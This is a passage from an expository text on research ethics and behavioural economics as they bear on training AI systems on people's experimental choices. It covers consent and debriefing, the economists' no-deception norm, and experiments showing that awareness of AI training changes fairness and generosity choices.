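Under these codes, low risk is only one of several conditions for withholding information from volunteers. The lab could probably satisfy a board that dividing $10 poses minimal risk, but that would not address the complaint. A volunteer who would have refused to help build the system has lost control over what she contributes to, even if she is paid and unharmed.

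The reply also covers only the risks to volunteers. The students who apply to the fund took no part in the study, but a system trained on it could leave some of them short of money. The Belmont Report recognises that research can affect society and particular groups, although it normally gives special weight to the people directly involved. A volunteer may care about those students, and her own low risk does not address that concern.

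Anonymity has a similar limit. Removing names protects a volunteer from exposure as long as nobody can work out who she is. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subject Research* (Siviglia, 2025) lists the likelihood of re-identification among the concerns that gaps in regulation leave open. But even perfect anonymity would not help a volunteer who objects to the system itself, because the company can still train on her choices without her name. The Common Rule requires consent forms to mention the possible reuse of data even after researchers have removed the identifiers, which implies that people may care about such reuse.

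Debriefing is a much better answer. The lab can explain the hardship fund to each volunteer as she finishes and ask whether it may pass her choices to the company. If she says no, the lab deletes them before the company receives anything. She has spent 20 minutes on a study she might have turned down, but she has not helped to build the system. If she says yes, the lab has a record of choices she made before she knew about the fund.

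Debriefing repairs less when a refusal comes too late to have any effect. If the lab writes to the volunteer six months later, after the company has trained its model, deleting her record will not remove what the model learned from it. The company would have to retrain the model without her data or find another way to undo their influence. TCPS 2 advises researchers to debrief people while withdrawal is still possible, for example before merging the data or removing identities. The APA's deadline, the end of data collection, would usually come before training too. The Common Rule requires only that participants receive additional pertinent information whenever appropriate, and its conditions for a waiver don't mention withdrawing data.

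If the lab anonymises the data by removing all identifiers immediately, it can no longer find the record of a volunteer who objects. It could avoid this by giving each volunteer a random code and keeping no list of who has which code.

TCPS 2 also allows a board to refuse withdrawal when withdrawal would skew the results and invalidate the study. The company might well invoke this, since the volunteers who object to the system could be unusually generous. But if the lab withheld the purpose and then refused to let people withdraw, the debriefing would inform them without giving them a choice. That would leave the original complaint unanswered, because what the study hid was how the data would be used. Debriefing also tends to work best when a study runs in a single round, because volunteers talk to each other and the next group may arrive already knowing about the fund.

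### Old experiments as training data

Researchers have trained a model of human behaviour on choices from experiments that mostly took place before anyone expected such a use. Marcel Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. They turned each person's session into text and used the text to adapt Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict what people would choose. The resulting model, Centaur, published in 2025, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did in almost all the experiments.

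Like the grocery company's old records, these choices show how people behave when they don't know they are training AI. But someone who chose between two gambles in 2015 had no opportunity to say whether she wanted her choices to train a language model.

Under the Common Rule, research on existing data generally does not count as research on human subjects if the researchers cannot readily identify anyone. Consent forms have had to include a statement about reuse only since the revised rule took general effect in January 2019, so many older forms probably said little or nothing about it. How the rule applies to AI was unsettled enough in 2022 that HHS asked its advisory committee, SACHRP (2022), when the people whose information is used in AI research are human subjects.

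Canadian guidance is more direct. According to the Panel on Research Ethics' *Broad consent*, researchers who want to use identifiable data outside the scope of the original consent generally have to contact the participants again, even if the consent form didn't mention future use. If the data are not identifiable, approval from an ethics board is enough. But if a participant declined future use, or the form promised no use beyond the original project, researchers may neither reuse the data nor ask the participant to reconsider.

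By those standards, much of Psych-101 looks defensible. Its purpose, predicting and understanding human choices, is close to that of the original experiments, and tracing tens of thousands of mostly anonymous participants would not be feasible. The materiality argument is also weaker here than in the hardship-fund case, because few of the original researchers could have foreseen that their data would train a model, and Centaur was not built to decide who gets anything.

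Part of the objection still holds. Binz and colleagues released the model for download, and a model that predicts people's choices could help an advertiser as well as a psychologist. Participants who were glad to help with a memory study might not have wanted to help an advertiser. Nobody can now ask most of them, so the sensible minimum is to check each source study's consent form and exclude any study whose form ruled out reuse. A developer who wanted to use the same records to allocate hardship grants should face a stricter review, because that purpose is much further from what participants agreed to.

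### What consent forms should say now

Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* reports that researchers, clinicians and institutions already train AI systems on de-identified data from human research. A psychologist who posts participants' individual choices online today can reasonably expect that someone will train a model on the data. Training is therefore an anticipated use of the data under TCPS 2, and the consent form should disclose it.

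Recent advice from ethics bodies addresses AI in general more than the specific statement in a consent form that participants' behaviour trains AI. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* applies whenever researchers use AI to interact with participants or to "access, analyze, or generate information" about them, which is broad enough to include training on their choices. The APA is still revising its ethics code. According to its *Ethics Committee Presents*, public comment closed in March 2025, and the task force was due to discuss the current draft at the APA's convention in August 2026.

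WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) argues that ethics committees examine research too early and that private companies may not submit their AI-related health research for review at all. Better consent forms alone cannot solve this problem. A committee that approves a dictator game study may never hear about a model that someone trains on the results five years later. The consent form may then be the only protection left, because it stays with the data and limits what later researchers may do.

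The Canadian guidance on broad consent offers a workable compromise about detail. Researchers can describe general categories of future use, and boards should not demand so much detail that broad consent becomes useless. They should normally let people agree to the study and to future use separately. For the lab's own plan, where the use is already known, a general category would be too vague. The form could say:

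"We will use your choices to train an AI system that divides a hardship fund between students."

For choices that the lab also intends to publish, it could add a separate question:

"May we publish your choices without your name? Other people could use them to train AI systems, including systems that make decisions about others. We cannot take the data back once we have published them."

A volunteer could then take part in the study and still refuse publication. The published data would include only the volunteers who agreed, and their choices may differ from those of the volunteers who refused. Researchers can at least report how many people refused and, if the volunteers allow it, compare the two groups' choices before releasing anything.

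## The rule in experimental economics against deceiving participants

Experimental economists have a rule, missing from the ethics codes, against telling participants anything false. This no-deception norm matters for AI training because the games that measure social preferences are standard tools of experimental economics, and because the easiest way to keep an awareness effect out of the data is to say something untrue or to say nothing.

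Suppose the hardship-fund study takes place in an economics department's lab, and the researchers would prefer that volunteers not think about the AI system when they divide the $10.

### What the norm forbids and how journals enforce it

The norm is mostly unwritten. Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, points out that economists have no formal ban on telling participants something false. The closest thing to a formal ban was a mention of deception in the editor's preface to the first issue of the journal *Experimental Economics*.

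Journals enforce the norm by rejecting papers. According to its *About this journal* page, Experimental Economics considers only studies that "do not employ deception of participants" and requires authors to submit the instructions that participants received. A reviewer can then compare the instructions with what the paper reports. An omission is harder to catch, because if neither the instructions nor the paper mentions the hardship fund, the reviewer has nothing to compare.

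Other written policies are milder. The *ESA Ethical Guidelines* (2022) of the Economic Science Association, which owns the journal, tell researchers to be truthful and to "avoid deception if at all possible". They also invite authors to ask the editors when the association's journals would consider a study with deception. Since January 2026 the Econometric Society has required authors who submit experiments to its journals to report any use of deception. The American Economic Association's *Policy for Papers Conducting Experiments and Collecting Primary Data* asks for the full instructions but doesn't mention deception. Reviewers have often been stricter than these policies. *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (Charness, Samek and van de Ven, 2021) quotes two experimenters who wrote in 2007 that reviewers would reject a paper with any deception.

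Most economists treat a false statement very differently from an omission. The economist John Hey saw "a world of difference" between telling people the wrong things and not telling them things, and he counted only the first as deception. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* describes a study that relied on this distinction. The researchers gave people unsolvable puzzles without saying so, and paid some of them according to the scores they reported. They argued that disclosure would have stopped people from revealing their true preferences for cheating. A developer could give a similar reason for not mentioning AI training.

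Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, distinguishes more carefully between lying and deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A statement is deceptive, whether or not it is true, if it moves someone's beliefs in a direction that the speaker thinks is wrong. A man of 58 who tells a stranger that his age is closer to 50 than to 40 has not lied, but she may conclude that he is in his late forties. By these definitions, economists forbid lies but tolerate some deception. Under the Economic Science Association's guidelines, which also use "deception" broadly, intentionally withholding "key information" is deception by omission and needs appropriate oversight.

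### Why economists object to false statements

Economists pay participants so that their choices have real consequences, and the payments work only if participants believe the instructions. For example, suppose a responder in the ultimatum game minds being behind (α = −1/2) and is offered $2 out of $10. If she believes the other player is real, accepting is worth 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −1 to her, so she rejects the offer.

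Now suppose she suspects that the other player is a computer, and she doesn't mind a computer getting $8. If she thinks the other player is real with probability q, accepting is worth 3 − 4q to her, so she accepts if q is below 3/4. A learner that assumes the instructions are true would infer that her α is at least −1/3, although her feelings about real people have not changed.

A similar problem arises in dictator games. Gneezy describes an experiment in which Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Moore found that strict anonymity made some participants doubt whether the recipient existed. This doubt affected their choices, so the researchers could no longer attribute a small gift simply to selfishness.

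The other practical argument is that one lab's deception can harm other labs' experiments. A lab that lies may get the data it wants, but its participants remain suspicious in the next experiment, where honest researchers cannot tell how much people discount their instructions. Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, told Gneezy half-jokingly that he might publish a paper with deception but would then reject every later paper from that lab. Cason and Wu (2018), in *Subject Pools and Deception in Agricultural and Resource Economics Experiments*, likewise write that economists avoid giving explicitly misleading information partly because it leads to a loss of experimental control.

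Hersch objects that the shared-trust argument for banning lies should also count against misleading silence. A volunteer who discovers that her choices trained the hardship-fund system may distrust the next lab whether the first lab lied to her or merely kept quiet. Economists can answer that a ban on false statements is workable but a requirement to disclose everything is not, since no set of instructions can include everything the experimenter knows. That explains why their rule covers only false statements, but silence can still damage trust.

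There is also a moral objection to deception, which Vernon Smith, who did much to establish the norm, later wrote was his real reason. Economists do not apply this objection consistently. Gneezy gives the example of audit studies, in which researchers send people to pose as car buyers or job applicants to detect discrimination. Economists publish these studies even though the people posing lie to the sellers and waste their time.

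### What deceived participants did afterwards

In *To deceive or not to deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested the shared-trust argument by breaking the norm. At a laboratory in Berkeley, 261 people played a game in which one player could send a partner up to $20, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner chose how much to return. For 132 people the partner was real. The other 129 believed theirs was too, but they played against a program that imitated earlier human players. The researchers told these 129 the truth while they waited for their money. Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to an apparently unrelated session, with an extra $10 for coming.

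Deceived participants came back less often than the others (51% against 58%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Among women the rates were 43% and 66%, and that difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Gneezy's summary, that significantly fewer deceived participants returned, is true only of the women. Deceived men came back more often than other men (65% against 48%), but the evidence for that difference is weaker.

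Those who returned played a dictator game with $20. The deceived participants kept almost the same amount on average as the others, $14.92 compared with $14.58. The groups also cooperated at similar rates in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

The groups differed more when they chose between safe and risky lotteries. A consistent person switches from safe to risky once as the odds of the larger prize improve. Nine of the 65 deceived participants (13.8%) switched back and forth, compared with 2 of the 77 others (2.6%). Jamison and colleagues suspect that some people had stopped taking the tasks seriously. But the overall difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and they could not tell whether deception had changed how people behaved or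 which people returned.

Losing women from the sample would be the more serious problem for someone who wants to learn social preferences. Extra contradictions would lower k, which measures how reliably people choose what is best for them, but a larger sample can partly make up for that. A larger sample recruited in the same way would still lack women who dislike deception.

In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022) tested lies about a study's purpose. Such lies are closer to a false account of how a lab will use the data than the Berkeley lie about a partner is. Over 2,000 online participants did coin-flip or die-roll tasks, in which people can earn more by misreporting the result. Lying to them about the study's purpose did not change how honest they were, even when the researchers provoked suspicion, and neither did past experience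 of deception. Many participants nevertheless had reservations about deception, and Rahwan and colleagues recommend it only as a last resort.

So the measured damage from one lie is modest, and the case for the norm depends partly on harm that these experiments could not detect. Participants can report a coin flip without thinking about anyone else, so an experiment on honesty may miss the distrust that would do most damage in a dictator game, where they need to believe that the person receiving their money is real.

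### Which practices economists find deceptive

Charness and colleagues emailed 1,554 experimental economists in 2018. Of these, 788 started the survey and 756 got far enough for the analysis. They rated seven practices from 1 (not at all deceptive) to 7 (extremely deceptive). In 2020, 445 students from the participant pools of three universities rated the same practices. These are the average ratings:

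| Practice | Economists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Using people's responses in a way the experimenter does not reveal | 3.18 | 3.72 |
| Promising random partners each round, but drawing them from a subgroup | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Not telling people that they are in a field experiment | 3.23 | 4.53 |
| Reporting the average choice of a sample without saying that it is unrepresentative | 3.76 | 3.86 |
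| Announcing 10 rounds, then adding 10 more | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| Relying on people to misread the instructions | 4.78 | 4.30 |
| Using actors or scripted computers without saying so | 5.33 | 4.20 |

The practice nearest to silent AI training is the unrevealed use of responses. Economists rated it the least deceptive of the seven practices, but its rating of 3, on a scale that starts at "not at all", means that they still found it somewhat deceptive. They also gave it 5.19 out of 7 for appropriateness where the question is important and no other good method exists. But the survey's examples of this practice were modest, such as showing a participant's predictions to other people or using answers from one part of an experiment to form groups in another, and neither would help to decide who gets money years later.

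Charness and colleagues did something similar in their own survey. They grouped economists by high, middling or low citation scores, sent each group a separate link, and used the grouping in their analysis without telling the respondents. They defend this as preserving anonymity, but accept that other researchers may feel differently.

Students considered deception in general much less unethical than economists did, rating it 2.75 out of 7 against the economists' 4.68. Yet they found hidden field experiments and unrevealed data use more deceptive than economists did. The researchers also asked how likely each practice was to affect students' answers if they knew about it. Unrevealed data use had the highest average, 4.45, followed by two other practices at 4.43. In effect, many students predicted that they would behave differently if they knew how a lab was using their responses.

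The survey also found that only 27% of the students knew that their lab had a no-deception policy. This is a practical weakness in the norm, because a lab can hardly benefit from a reputation for honesty if most of its participants don't know about it.

### Online experiments and AI systems that do not exist

Gneezy doubts that economists can protect their reputation online, where economists and psychologists study the same people, who have little reason to know which rules apply. He proposes keeping the strict norm in physical laboratories, especially for games about social preferences. Online, economists would still not lie, but they could mislead people if the benefits justified it. He also raises the possibility of an online platform with strict rules that every participant knows. Value learning would fit better on that platform than under the looser rule, because the dictator game depends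 on people believing that the recipient is real.

Experiments on AI have added to the distrust. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes studies in which researchers claimed to use an AI that did not exist. In one, a "simulated AI" with 75% accuracy advised participants on replacing the ingredients of a meal. The researchers had not trained a model, because they wanted to control the mistakes in the advice. In another study, the model was real, but the researchers told participants it was 85% accurate when its accuracy on the full training data was 70.8%. In one phase of that experiment, after the researchers had reversed some of its predictions, its accuracy was 58.3%.

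Some researchers still deceive participants. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), researchers told participants that an autonomous AI was working on the same moral decisions. In fact, a confederate was playing recorded messages in a robotic voice, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

Collins worries about people who spend their days taking studies on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and repeatedly learn from debriefings that a researcher fooled them. If they assume that the "AI" in an experiment is just a script, they may disbelieve a true notice about AI training. They would then choose as if no AI were learning from them, and a researcher who counted them as aware would underestimate the effect of awareness. Collins notes that language models have weakened the technical excuse for using fake AI, because a working system is now much easier to build.

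### Five things a lab could do about training

The survey did not ask about AI training, so applying the norm to the hardship-fund study takes some inference.

If the lab explains the game and the payments but doesn't mention AI, most economists would probably not treat this as forbidden deception, given their mild ratings of unrevealed data use. But they might judge it more harshly than the survey's examples, because training affects other people and could well change what volunteers choose. An earlier survey by Michał Krawczyk found that economists and students think worse of deception when it affects behaviour or willingness to take part. The lab would also have to make sure the rest of its instructions are true. If they say "Your decision affects only your own payment and the other person's", that is a lie, because the lab plans to use the decision to train AI.

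A lab that writes "We will not use your choices to train AI" and then gives those choices to the company has clearly broken the norm. Charness and colleagues did not ask economists to rate lies of this kind, because they assumed that researchers should avoid explicit deception. The lie might not even make participants behave as if they were unaware of the training. It could make some people think of AI training who otherwise wouldn't have, and anyone who disbelieved the denial might choose as if the training were real.

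A researcher who wants to measure the awareness effect might tell half the volunteers that their choices will train an AI, but train nothing. Economists would count this as deception, since the statement is false and concerns the consequences of a choice. It seems more innocent than hiding real training, because nobody's data end up in a system they dislike. But a volunteer might give away an extra $2 because she hopes to teach the AI to be generous. She would then have given up money for training that never happens, which is close to a lab withholding a payment it had promised.

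The survey offers only a rough comparison for this case. Economists gave undisclosed actors and scripted computers their highest rating for deception, but secretly using a scripted computer differs from claiming to train a model that nobody trains. Disbelief also shrinks the measured effect. If the notice raises rejections by 20 percentage points only among people who believe it, and half of the participants do, the researcher will measure an effect of 10 points. The simplest remedy is to make the statement true by training a model, as some of the experiments on awareness did.

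The survey gives more direct evidence on vague descriptions. When Charness and colleagues asked economists for alternatives to unrevealed data use, eleven suggested vague wording or omission, and four suggested saying that the lab would use the choices later without saying how, so that participants could not game the system. On that evidence, economists would probably accept "We will also use your choices to develop software". They would be less comfortable with "We will use your choices to study generosity" if the lab chose those words to make volunteers assume the data had no other use. That resembles relying on people to misread the instructions, which economists rated 4.78. The survey's example was calling an outcome "random" when its chances were 75% and 25% and the experiment depended on people assuming 50%.

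A literally true statement may still be deceptive. Collins discusses a study in which researchers told some participants that an "algorithm" had estimated how attractive a person was. The algorithm only averaged other people's estimates. The researchers believed this wording avoided deception, but Collins was not convinced, because most readers would imagine something more sophisticated.

Finally, the lab might think of training AI on the data only after the experiment. If its instructions were true and it had no such plan, it deceived nobody. By Gneezy's definition, a speaker who believes what he says is not lying. The closest practice in the survey is announcing ten rounds and then adding ten more, which economists rated 3.88, but experimenters who do this normally plan the extra rounds from the start. If the instructions promised to use the data for one study only, training would break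 that promise, even if it was sincere, and volunteers who heard about it would have good reason to doubt the lab's next promise. A lab that decides to train on its data every semester has a plan, and economists should judge it as they would any other lab that doesn't disclose its plan.

### Where the norm and the ethics codes disagree

The norm is stricter about false statements than the ethics codes are. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers misled participants about AI support for their task. An ethics committee in St. Gallen approved the study, and the researchers debriefed everyone and gave them another chance to withdraw consent. Psychologists could defend this under the APA's standard. The journal *Experimental Economics* would not consider the paper, however harmless the deception or thorough the debriefing.

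The disagreement is partly about what debriefing does. Under the ethics codes, debriefing gives participants back some control over their data. But it also tells them that researchers lie, which matters for the shared-trust argument because some of them will soon sign up for another experiment. By that argument alone, a lie that nobody ever discovered would be better than one revealed in debriefing, so economists who reject undiscovered lies also need the moral objection.

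Some economists would relax the rule. David Cooper suggested in 2014 that deception could be acceptable if it does no more harm than an ordinary economic experiment, the study would be prohibitively difficult without it, the researchers debrief participants, and the study is valuable enough to justify the drawbacks of deception. Ethics boards already apply similar conditions.

The norm against deception is more lenient about omissions than informed consent is. The economics department could probably leave the hardship fund out of its instructions without breaking the norm, as long as every remaining sentence was true. An ethics board would be harder to satisfy, because informed consent requires disclosing whatever a reasonable volunteer would want to know. A paper can therefore comply with a journal's ban on deception even though participants never gave properly informed consent to the use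 of their choices.

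## What people do when told that their choices train an AI

Two research groups have tested how people choose when they know that an AI is learning from them. If a notice about AI training did not change people's choices, developers could follow every disclosure rule without making their data less valid.

Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people who know that their choices train an AI reject more unfair offers, even if only strangers will ever deal with the AI. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval found that people did not become more generous when they learned that their choices would also affect strangers through an AI. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the two studies compared.

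### Twenty-four offers and a picture of a webcam

In the first of two experiments from 2023, Treiman and colleagues analysed the choices of 213 people from Prolific, an online platform that supplies research participants. Everyone played the responder in 24 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round they accepted or rejected a split of $10 that would give them between $1 and $6. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and higher offers as fair.

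The experiment randomly assigned people to two groups. In one, 110 people read that their responses would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. The instructions didn't explain how the AI would learn. In every round, this group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 people saw no webcam and read nothing about training. Because assignment was random, the difference between the groups' choices estimates the average effect of knowing about the training.

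People who knew about the training rejected more unfair offers, but both groups accepted fair offers at about the same rate. Judging from the test statistics, the gap in acceptance of unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations, between a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5) by the usual convention. Only one of the two statistical methods showed that people who knew about the training accepted fewer offers overall, but both showed that they responded more strongly to how much they were offered.

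The money at stake was tiny. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid each person 5% of what they had earned in it. Accepting $2 therefore paid 10 cents if that round was drawn, which had a 1 in 24 chance of happening. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all twelve unfair offers gave up an average of 5 cents.

Even a selfish person might have thought this was worth it. The follow-up session paid 15% instead of 5%, so if the AI learned to offer $5 where it would have offered $2, she would earn 45 cents more whenever such a round counted. The first experiment therefore could not show whether people wanted fairness or wanted to earn a little more later.

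### When only strangers will face the AI

Treiman and colleagues ran the second experiment to separate these motives. They told 127 people that they would later face the AI they trained, and another 107 that only other participants would face it. A control group of 101 people read nothing about training.

Both groups that knew about the training rejected more unfair offers than the control group did. The gaps were larger this time, at about 0.62 standard deviations for people who would face the AI themselves and 0.69 for people training it for others. These two groups did not differ reliably, so the hope of better offers later cannot be the main reason they rejected more.

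Participants may not have acted purely out of concern for strangers. They all expected a follow-up session, so they might have taught the AI to be fair in the hope that others were doing the same for them. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by running only one session, so that nobody could benefit from anyone else's teaching.

In the second experiment, people who knew about the training also accepted fewer of the fair offers than the control group did. Most of this difference came from offers of $4, which both groups had accepted equally often in the first experiment. Whether people accept $4 matters a great deal to a developer who wants to learn the smallest share they will accept. The two experiments used the same game, platform and payments but gave noticeably different estimates of the awareness effect. Some of that difference may be chance, but applying a correction from a published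 experiment to a developer's own data would be risky.

Keeping only the offers from human partners would not clean the data either. Participants treated offers from people and from the AI alike, although several earlier experiments had found that people accept unfair offers more readily from a machine than from a person. Treiman and colleagues suspect that the plain outline of a person on the screen was too anonymous to provoke much feeling. In the training groups, the webcam and its label appeared with both kinds of partner, so participants had a chance to teach the AI with every answer.

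The webcam also makes it harder to say what caused the effect. People in the training groups were told that their choices would train an AI, reminded of it 24 times, and shown a picture that might have made them feel watched. A group that saw the webcam but had no AI to train would have helped to separate these influences. The experiments measured the effect of a very prominent notice, so they don't show that choices would change as much if the grocery company's customers read about the training only once, when they opened an account. In the 2026 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people who agreed to the training without reading about it behaved much like people who didn't know about it.

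### What happened after the training ended

The 2024 paper by Treiman and colleagues reports five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's announcement of the results. Some participants learned that their answers would train an AI to make offers, and others did not. Those who knew changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from it themselves.

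The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that this time their answers would not train an AI. People who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit, and Communications of the ACM quotes Ho as saying that the changes "persisted over time".

This means the grocery company could not run its training for a month, announce that it had finished, and then treat its customers' next choices as unaware behaviour. Researchers who observe the same people with and without a notice have the same problem. If they give the notice first, it may still influence the choices people make without it, which would make the measured awareness effect too small.

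Habit is a plausible explanation, but there are others. People like to be consistent, and someone who turned down $3 last time may feel silly accepting it now. Some participants may not have believed that the training had stopped. A second session also includes only the people who come back, and if knowing about the training affects who returns, the groups are no longer comparable. A habit should fade with time or practice, but disbelief could last as long as people distrust the researchers.

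Kool offered a more modest explanation of the shift itself. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and he said in the university's announcement that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said. If he is right, the notice worked mainly by making people think about fairness, rather than by giving them an AI to teach, and it would be unsurprising that they kept thinking about fairness when they were no longer training one.

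### Training an AI to respond to offers

In the experiments described so far, the AI was learning to make offers. Rejecting a $2 offer taught it to offer more, so anyone who expected to face it later had a selfish reason to reject. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool removed that reason by having participants train an AI that would respond to offers.

Suppose a participant knows that she will later propose splits to the AI she is training. If it has learned to accept $2, she can keep $8. Accepting $2 now therefore earns her money today and again when the AI accepts her own low offer. Rejecting it costs her $2 and makes the AI harder to exploit. A participant who carefully maximised her earnings would accept every offer.

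In three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own or other participants' proposals. They still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely more on intuition than deliberation when they train AI.

The choices alone cannot show whether people rejected unfair splits without thinking. A participant might think hard, decide that nobody should accept an unfair split, and reject $2. Someone who hadn't thought about it could give the same answer. But the result counts strongly against the idea that people who know about the training will mostly exploit it for profit. An AI trained to imitate these answers would turn down money on its users' behalf, even though some of the participants who trained it stood to gain from an AI that accepted.

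### Dictators who trained a real algorithm

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used the dictator game instead. In the summer of 2020 they recruited 322 students at Goethe University Frankfurt, who took part over Zoom because of the pandemic. They paired the students and made one member of each pair the dictator, for a total of 161 dictators.

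Both members of a pair first completed five tedious tasks and earned the same number of points, so neither had a better claim to the money. The dictator then made 30 choices, each between two ways of dividing points worth real euros. For example, one option might give the dictator €8 and the recipient €2, while the other gave each of them €5. Klockmann and colleagues called an option selfish if it gave the dictator at least as much as the alternative did. In some choices the selfish option was also better for the recipient, so the most informative choices are those in which one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the recipient.

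After the 30 choices, an algorithm made a 31st on the dictator's behalf. The algorithm was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. In the baseline, it learned only from that dictator's own choices. The researchers paid out one of the 30 choices, drawn at random, and the algorithm's choice, so dictators had a good reason to care what the algorithm learned. Participants earned €13.17 on average for a session of about 45 minutes.

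Every dictator knew all this before making the first choice, and it was true, so the experiment complied with the no-deception norm. The researchers varied whom the algorithm would affect and whether the dictator could end up with a recipient's payoff:

| Consequences of the training | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm decides for the dictator's own pair (baseline) | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
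| It also helps to decide for a future pair of strangers | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| It also helps to decide for a future pair, and the dictator earns half of the future dictator's payoff | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| It also helps to decide for a future pair, and the dictator has an even chance of earning half of the future recipient's payoff instead | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| It decides only for the dictator's own pair, with an even chance that the two payoffs are swapped | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% |

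Dictators whose data would affect future strangers were about as selfish as those in the baseline group. But with 34 dictators in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change. The results are compatible with anything from about 7 percentage points less selfishness to 9 points more. The dictators' influence on the strangers was also reduced, because the algorithm that decided for the future pair gave equal weight to the choices of that pair's own dictator.

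Behaviour changed most clearly when dictators risked ending up with a recipient's payoff. Among those certain to earn half of the future dictator's payoff, 73.0% of choices were selfish, compared with 58.7% among those who might get half of the future recipient's payoff instead. In games where interests conflicted, the gap was almost 25 percentage points and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Dictators who faced this risk also took about 41% longer over each choice.

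Some of this is self-interest, since anyone who might receive the recipient's payoff has a reason to make it larger. Klockmann and colleagues calculated how much self-interest alone should affect a dictator's choices. A purely selfish dictator would earn money from dictators' payoffs and recipients' payoffs in a ratio of 2.25 to 0.25, so she would choose as if she put a weight of 0.10 on the recipient.

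The estimated weights rose by more than that. The weight on the recipient's payoff went from −0.04 to 0.25 when the dictator was behind (α), and from 0.34 to 0.51 when she was ahead (β). The rise in β is enough to change her choice between keeping €8 while the recipient gets €2 and taking €5 each. The uneven split is worth 8 − 6β to her, which is about 6 at a β of 0.34 and slightly less than 5 at 0.51. The even split is worth 5, so she switches to sharing equally.

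Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing what position they will hold in it. On this interpretation, uncertainty about their own place made dictators think about the future pair more broadly. The evidence that the future pair affected choices is weaker than the evidence that the risk of swapped payoffs did. When the payoffs might be swapped but no future pair existed, 63.9% of choices were selfish. Most of the differences between this group and the one with a future pair were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

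### One contributor among a hundred

Most AI systems learn from many people, so any one person may have little influence on the result. Pivotality is how much one person's data can change what the trained system does. In the baseline, the dictator was fully pivotal, because the algorithm learned from nobody else. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, used the same 30 games and varied this influence:

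| Whose choices trained the algorithm | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone, for her own pair (baseline) | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator's and one other person's, for both of their pairs | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator's and 99 other people's, for her own pair | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| The dictator's alone, for a different pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |

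Dictators chose more selfishly when other people's choices also trained the AI. Sharing the training with one person had nearly the same effect as sharing it with 99. This is surprising if people were calculating their influence, because a dictator who supplies half of the data has fifty times as much influence as one who supplies 1%. Perhaps what matters to people is whether somebody else is also responsible.

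Another possible explanation is that the dictator who supplies 1% of the data takes more now to make up for losing most of her influence over her own earnings from the algorithm. The group that trained the algorithm for a different pair tests this explanation. Those dictators had no influence over what the algorithm would pay them, yet they chose almost exactly as the baseline group did. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that a weaker sense of responsibility made people more selfish, and they maintain this in the published version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025).

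The groups were small here as well. Selfish choices were about 9 percentage points more common in the group with 99 other contributors than in the baseline, but the data are compatible with a difference of about 1 to 16 points. The baseline is also the same 34 people as in the study of future pairs, so if they were unusually generous, both papers would be affected. An unusually generous baseline seems unlikely, because three other groups with fixed roles and full or substantial influence had rates between 70.9% and 73.0%.

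The researchers also asked dictators in the three other groups to guess what an algorithm trained on other people's choices would do. Those who expected it to be selfish tended to be more selfish. The link was strongest among people who trained the algorithm alone for a different pair, and it was not significant among those who supplied only 1% of the data. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people need an excuse to be selfish only when they have real influence, and that they use others' selfishness as that excuse. This evidence is only a correlation, though, and selfish people may simply assume that others are like them.

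These results are relevant to any developer who trains an AI on choices from thousands of people and tells them so. Her contributors resemble the dictators who supplied 1% of the data, and they may choose more selfishly than they would if each had an algorithm of their own. That could move their choices closer to unaware behaviour or further from it. If dictators who didn't know about the training would make 80% of their choices selfishly, spreading the influence over many people would bring aware choices closer to unaware ones, but if they would make 70% selfishly, it would push the two apart. The Frankfurt experiments didn't include any dictators who were unaware of the training, so she can't use them to determine which is the case.

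### Why the two programmes seem to disagree

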